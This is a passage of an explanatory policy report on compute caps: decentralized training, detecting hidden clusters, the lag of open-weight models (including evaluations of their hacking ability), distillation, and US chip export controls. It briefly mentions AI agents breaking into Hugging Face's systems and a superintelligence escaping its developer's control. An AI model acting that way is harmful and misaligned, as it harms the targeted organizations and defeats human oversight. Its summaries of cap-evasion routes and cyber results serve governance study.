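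Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI-run research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research task quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress. They must also become more efficient, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more tasks without supplying any more research labor.

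The efficiency condition is closer to failing than the capability condition. It requires each doubling of total research effort to at least double the work a chip can do. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold, which puts the ratio of their growth rates at 1.07, barely above the required 1. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns against reading that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

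A freeze on construction would resemble this model, because existing chips could still run AI systems that do AI research. However, Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. Ho thinks these needs will probably prevent runaway progress, though he does not rule it out. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown at what point such obstacles would slow AI-run research. If AI research needs little besides inference, a treaty that caps only training would leave much of it unrestricted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that inspectors might then have to detect AI research among other inference work, or verify that chips run only approved models.

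Better measurements of efficiency progress could narrow the disagreement. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of that progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether research keeps accelerating, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Research kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

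To learn whether small developers benefit as much as large ones, researchers would need to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at much larger scales, with modern data and post-training. The erosion formula would apply to developers of every size if the compute-equivalent gain stayed constant as runs grew, but if the gain kept rising, small developers would remain further behind than the formula suggests. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, the compute for one 10²² FLOP run costs about $7,000, so a government could afford many. Ho also suggests studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute. Progress in post-training will be harder to measure without developers' help, because they publish little about how much compute post-training takes.

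## Whether large models can be trained on scattered hardware

Compute caps depend on authorities noticing large training runs, which is fairly easy while each run needs one enormous data center. Distributed training spreads a run over separate sites or many small machines, so no single site has to be large. Engineers have shown that this works, but the largest model that independent participants have trained together over the internet used only about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025.

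### Why chips normally sit close together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. Each group calculates a change to the weights, and the groups average these changes so that every copy makes the same update before the next batch begins. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If the model is too big for one chip, chips that hold different layers must also pass intermediate results back and forth.

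All this traffic needs very fast connections. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Home internet connections are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers, so chips connected over them would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

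Breakdowns are another problem, because a single failed chip can hold up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta could swap in spare machines and restart from a saved copy, but a project that relies on other people's computers has to keep going when those computers disconnect without warning.

### Letting each site work alone

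DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known way to reduce the traffic. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. If site i ends up with weights θᵢ, the sites combine their work, in the simplest version, as

new θ = θ + average of (θᵢ − θ),

and start again. They communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Experiments in 2023 used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

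Sites can also shrink the messages. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants sent only the largest changes to the weights and saved the rest for later messages, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. Because they trained for 30 steps between messages, total traffic fell more than 4,000-fold. In a test of the 72-billion-parameter model, chips computed for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model about a seventh of the size, the figure was 82 percent.

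Even chips that stay busy can do less useful work when training is spread across sites, because the copies of the model diverge as they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting training compute by a third. If the same loss recurred with every eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data center to produce an equally good model.

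DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, so home computers can't use it to train large models. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, avoided this by splitting a model into seven stages and giving each participant only one. They compressed the signals between stages about 100-fold. For the same computing power, their system did 63 percent as much training as a cluster of H100s in one place. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes another low-communication method, for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

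### One owner or many contributors

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two practices that policy debates often confuse. It uses "distributed" only when one organization trains a model across several of its own data centers, and "decentralised" when many people contribute hardware to a project and nobody is in overall control.

Large companies already train models across multiple sites. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The article also describes how a company could run a 10-gigawatt training job across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. The network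 would add less than 1 percent to construction costs and at most five days to a 100-day run. The fiber would be fast enough for the sites to still exchange updates after every batch.

Splitting a training run across sites this way would hinder detection only if regulators were looking for a single giant site. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, 15 times the threshold in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill, so satellites and power companies would easily find it. A regulator could then ask the owner for the total compute. Splitting would weaken a local moratorium more, because a company barred from building a huge campus in one county could build several smaller ones elsewhere. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because it is simpler to run.

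Decentralized training threatens the cap because every participant might own too few chips to have to register them, and no company would be responsible for reporting the total or obeying an order to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network without a central coordinator might have no off-switch. But a project that recruits strangers has to advertise, so a government could find out about it and make joining illegal.

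Ownership alone does not determine which practice is more dangerous to a cap. A rich company or a government could secretly operate hundreds of small sites of its own. This would count as distributed training under Kryś and colleagues' definition, but it would threaten a cap as much as a volunteer network would, and it would not require public recruiting.

None of these arrangements reduces the amount of compute a model needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, and export controls on chips to remain relevant.

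### The largest decentralized runs

The table compares the main decentralized runs with two conventionally trained models. Where developers gave no total, the FLOP figures are estimates from the training compute formula used earlier.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved participants at a time, with 112 H100s |
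| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| Marin 535B | 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | About 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | One cluster |
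| Grok 4 | 2025 | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | One company |

Covenant-72B is the largest decentralized run known so far. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data center chips. Only about 135 of these chips were contributing at any time. The model did roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, although Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience 40B did much worse, scoring 24 percent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about the score expected from guessing.

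Pluralis-8B came closer to being trained on ordinary machines. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and the model's error stayed close to that of a model trained in one place. But at the same pace, the network would need more than four years to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 400 years to reach 10²⁶.

A modest cluster can easily supply more training compute than these networks. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, was due to finish pre-training its model on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run uses 11 server racks, or 792 chips, and more than five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). It will still use less than a hundredth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

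Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralized runs would have matched the frontier in about five and a half years. But growth has recently been far slower than twentyfold, judging by Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run as of 2026, which used less than twice the compute of Consilience 40B.

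The scale of decentralized training depends mainly on how many people would lend their chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. In theory, they could have done 10²⁴ FLOP in five days and 2 × 10²⁵ in 100 days, more than enough to exceed the draft treaty's cap. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying these figures directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of calculation. Epoch AI also considers the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a frontier-scale training run, but Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

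Post-training is easier to spread across scattered machines, because much of the work is running the model to produce answers for a program to grade. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed slightly worse than the original model, though the cause is unclear. The company trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Because post-training is easier to scatter, a treaty's separate limit on modifying existing models may be harder to enforce than its limit on training new ones.

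### What BlockTrain shows

BlockTrain, which Toth and Oprisa described in June 2026, divides a neural network into blocks that can each be trained without the others. In ordinary training, the first layers can't improve until they receive an error signal that has passed back through all the later ones. BlockTrain instead trains each block separately to recover the right answer from a version with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs from block to block. A machine can train its block using a few gigabytes of memory.

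The results come from a model of about 12 layers that predicts Wikipedia text one byte at a time. When it was trained on a single computer, its error was 1.359, close to the 1.32 of a similar network trained normally. With six workers on one eight-chip machine, the error was 1.385, but a run over the public internet brought it down only to 1.811. In simulations, quality held up when 86 percent of the updates arrived in time but fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent did.

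Toth and Oprisa also give a figure of 75.8 billion parameters, but it comes from a test of how fast three computers could run a network of that size. They did not train such a model. BlockTrain shows that a small network can learn in separate pieces, but provides no evidence yet about large ones.

### Finding scattered clusters, and the cost of looking

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to estimate that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with clusters too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule. Rahman's colleagues at MIRI drafted the treaty, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the estimate goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates to models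 up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer never runs short of good training data.

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
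| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

A memory limit works because a site that trains alone has to store the whole model. Rahman proposes requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that an illegal developer would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. More sites would require more electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project. Most research workstations and single servers would remain exempt.

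If a memory limit were not enough, Barnett suggests requiring smaller clusters to register, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Halving the draft treaty's limit, for example, would lower it to eight H100s, the size of a standard AI server. Officials would then have to deal with many more universities and small businesses. Barnett also mentions using intelligence agencies and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Rahman expects traffic monitoring to achieve very little.

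Electricity records may be more useful. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster at the draft treaty's limit would continuously use about as much power as 20 American homes. Power companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, a utility looking for cannabis growers compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut theft by more than 80 percent.

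Parshall considers random inspections as a way to find clusters hidden inside larger businesses. If K of N possible sites contain hidden chips, inspectors need to visit about 3N/K sites for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. With 100 hidden clusters among 200,000 businesses, that would be 6,000 visits. Many of Parshall's scenarios require no more inspections per year than the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government already carries out. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP might escape detection at that rate, because it needs fewer sites than a larger run.

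That would still be a considerable intrusion. Most of the businesses would have done nothing to arouse suspicion, and Sacramento's utility has already been sued for giving police lists of customers who used a lot of power. The inspections may be legal, because US law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes. The method also requires power records that inspectors can trust, and they could not trust them if a foreign government were hiding the clusters.

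### What would show a cap to be unenforceable

The decentralized runs so far fall short of breaking the draft treaty's rules. Covenant-72B used about half the compute the treaty would allow, and its participants' hardware would have had to be registered, since eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s by Parshall's figures, just over the limit of 16. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on small machines but used only about a fortieth of the permitted compute.

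A training run that used well over 10²⁴ FLOP on machines below the registration limit would show that someone could break the cap, provided the model was nearly as good as one trained with the same compute in a single data center. Public projects cannot show whether authorities could catch the people responsible, because they recruit openly and publish their progress. A cap would be unenforceable if a developer could train a dangerous model this way before inspectors using chip registries, power records and paid informants could find the run.

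## How soon frontier abilities reach open models and ordinary machines

Most people who want a capable AI model don't need to train one, because several developers release open-weight models that anyone can download for free and run without the developer's knowledge. Once a model trained in a large data center gains a dangerous ability, how soon outsiders get it depends mainly on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the frontier. Recent estimates of that lag range from about three to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

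### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day of the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which it would have at least matched the leading closed model. To allow for chance, Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them.

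That is a lenient standard. When the researchers required the open model to score higher, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests an even longer lag, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of about three months since 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.3). It used a different method then, so the small increase since is weak evidence of a trend. The lag has also varied a lot. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in mid-2024, but OpenAI's first reasoning models then put closed developers ahead again.

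A wider comparison, with about 110 data points from 17 tests, measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, which makes their models look better than they are. Some of the difference may instead come from how private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, the owners of these tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score.

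The US government found a similar pattern. In April, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

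CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits these numbers to the results so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
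|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Leaked questions are one defect of the public tests. Another is that all three models score so close to the maximum that even a large gap in ability would hardly show.

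CAISI measured the lag between countries rather than between open and closed models, although DeepSeek V4 is open. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and at times by as much as 14 months.

### Whether the gap is growing

The 17-test comparison finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide recent AI into an early era, a reasoning era and an agent era, and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open developers took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from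 the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are few for a trend, and the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The 8.5 months run from o1-preview to a revised version of R1 in May 2025, but in the 17-test comparison the original R1 passed o1-preview on several tests in half that time. Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly the first model of a new kind loses its lead, and newer closed models can pull further ahead in the meantime. They also don't fully trust their own scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined tests, but SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for its daily work.

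The trend is therefore unsettled. On tests that developers could not easily prepare for, most estimates of the lag fall between four and ten months. The real lag may be longer, because closed developers don't release all their best models and outsiders can't test the ones they keep. The estimates also cover only closed models that open ones have already matched, so they don't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

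### Hacking and biology

An average across mathematics, science and office work is a poor guide to danger, because the abilities most relevant to catastrophic misuse are in hacking and biology. Researchers have measured the lag in hacking several times.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In the network attacks, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

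Others have found similar lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at hacking, and with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, overall. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives the latest figure.

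| Hacking ability | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between frontier and open models seems to have narrowed up to the summer of 2026 and may have widened a little since. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If the lag is six or seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview in late 2026.

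Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, trailed the best models in two tests of cyberattack ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in about half the cases and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access.

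The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Epoch AI's general index allows an indirect comparison. OpenAI's o3, the 2025 model that beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions, scores 147.3, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 passed that score in January 2026. If biological skill roughly follows general ability, which is uncertain, people can now run models similar to those that gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory trial described earlier. They can also run them without safety classifiers, as the trial did, and stronger models will presumably follow.

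### What fits on a home computer

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it, because a computer can run a model quickly only if the weights fit in the memory of its graphics cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that trailed the frontier by about six or seven months on three of four measures. The lag was just over a year on the fourth, a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

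To save memory, home users round each weight to a 4-bit number, or half a byte. The memory for the weights alone, in bytes, is then

parameters × 4 / 8.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | 32 GB gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model for one card | 40 billion | 20 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 44 |

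A card also needs memory for the text the model is working on. Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software, which limits a 32 GB card to models of roughly 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which would take more than twice as much memory for text and, by the same arithmetic, lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

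The lag may now be shorter or longer than the 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months, and Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate for consumer cards by the end of October 2026. In 2025, small models were improving faster than the frontier on the ranking of preferred answers, so the lag may have shrunk. But developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use was probably already longer than 6 to 12 months. The best open models have also become far too large to run on one card. Running Kimi K3 at home would take about $110,000 worth of gaming cards, plus the computers to hold them.

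Few people need to do that, because they can rent cloud servers. CAISI ran its tests of GLM-5.2 on cloud servers after downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Renting leaves billing records, and owning enough hardware could attract attention under a strict treaty. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 18, but smaller open models would run comfortably below the limit.

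### How much distillation contributes

Developers of open models stay within months of the frontier with far less computing power. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, often including the reasoning behind those answers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

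The experiments with R1 also show the limits of the technique. The smaller the pupil, the more it loses, especially on hard problems.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
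| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and far more for a single narrow skill. He doubts it can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models may also do better on tests than elsewhere, and a developer's model still has to learn hard reasoning by trial and error.

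Companies behind the frontier copy the leaders' ideas as well as their models' answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

Together, these sources can save a great deal of compute. Estimates in Epoch AI's data put the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of Grok 4, from half a year earlier, at 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute but scored slightly lower. The Grok figure is rough, and Ho suspects the model was inefficient for its size. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, used roughly 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 2 points higher. Nobody has worked out how much of these savings comes from distillation and how much from better methods and data.

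Despite that uncertainty, in July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 was released in early June, according to Cloutier and colleagues' dates, so its answers could have shaped at most the last few weeks of Kimi K3's training. Those weeks may still have mattered, because developers do their post-training last.

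On September 8, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. Neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

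These defenses may be having an effect. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the blocks or the computing limits caused it, because both tightened within weeks of each other.

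### Released models and future ones

Open-weight models can end up on ordinary machines, but they are trained on large clusters. At the cautious rate used earlier, training Kimi K2.5 would have occupied about 5,600 H100s for a month, and GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took about three quarters as much compute. All three used at least four times the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, on clusters that inspectors would have had a fair chance of finding. A working worldwide cap would therefore stop the next open model of this kind, along with the closed models that its developer might learn from.

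By the same estimates, these models stayed below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although they came close to the best closed models of several months earlier. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If a limit held only American companies at their present level and foreign developers of open models carried on, open models could reach that level within a year or so. It might take longer than the past lag suggests, because those developers would have no newer American models to learn from.

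A cap cannot undo the release of a model that is already public. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Copies are also widespread. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. Ho cautions that such rankings mislead, since most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

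Released models can also improve with further training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough compute could attempt something similar. The draft treaty's separate limit on further training is meant to prevent this.

Open release also has benefits. Hospitals and companies can run open models without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can study them closely. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

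A lag of several months helps more when defenders can act quickly. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for organizations that can use the best closed models, but hospitals and others without staff to install fixes may not be ready when it ends.

Even a quick security fix can help an attacker, because it reveals the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The lag between frontier and open models gives no protection against this kind of attack, since an open model can already carry it out. Browser makers would have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

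In biology, a lag of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law on DNA screening and get manufacturers around the world to follow it. The lag hardly matters for the danger that most concerns supporters of the treaty. If a superintelligence escaped its developer's control, the first such model would cause the harm, no matter how long open developers took to match it.

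## What export controls on AI chips have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, the longest real test of limiting compute. Chinese developers have had far less computing power than their American rivals, yet their best models have stayed within months of the frontier. Supporters of compute limits cite the chip shortage, while critics emphasize how little Chinese models lag.

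### How the controls work

Companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send covered chips to China. This includes chips made in Taiwan, because manufacturers there use American technology. Other rules restrict chipmaking equipment to keep China from making its own chips. The first Trump administration had already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee.

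BIS rates a chip's speed by its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by developing the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on H800s for about $5.6 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That cost covers 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 1,900 chips running for two months, and excludes experiments and post-training. The first rule allowed the chip DeepSeek used for this run, though critics often cite the company as proof that the controls failed.

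| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for AI chips with high speed and fast links, and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Fast links no longer matter, so the H800 needs a license; Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing tiers for the whole world and covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license |
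| May 2025 | The new administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an upgraded H100 |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies; most of the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

Allowing H200 exports was a large concession. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP expected the H200 to remain highly useful for frontier work throughout 2026. The government also considered allowing exports of the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. IFP estimated that Chinese developers could use the B30A to build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar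 cost.

### Closing the route through overseas data centers

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo.

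"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. At the cautious rate used earlier, 760 H100s would take about seven months to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The threshold lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for ordinary business but not for frontier training.

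Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of smuggling. Sales to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule's main weakness is that it depends on what the seller knows about the data center's customers.

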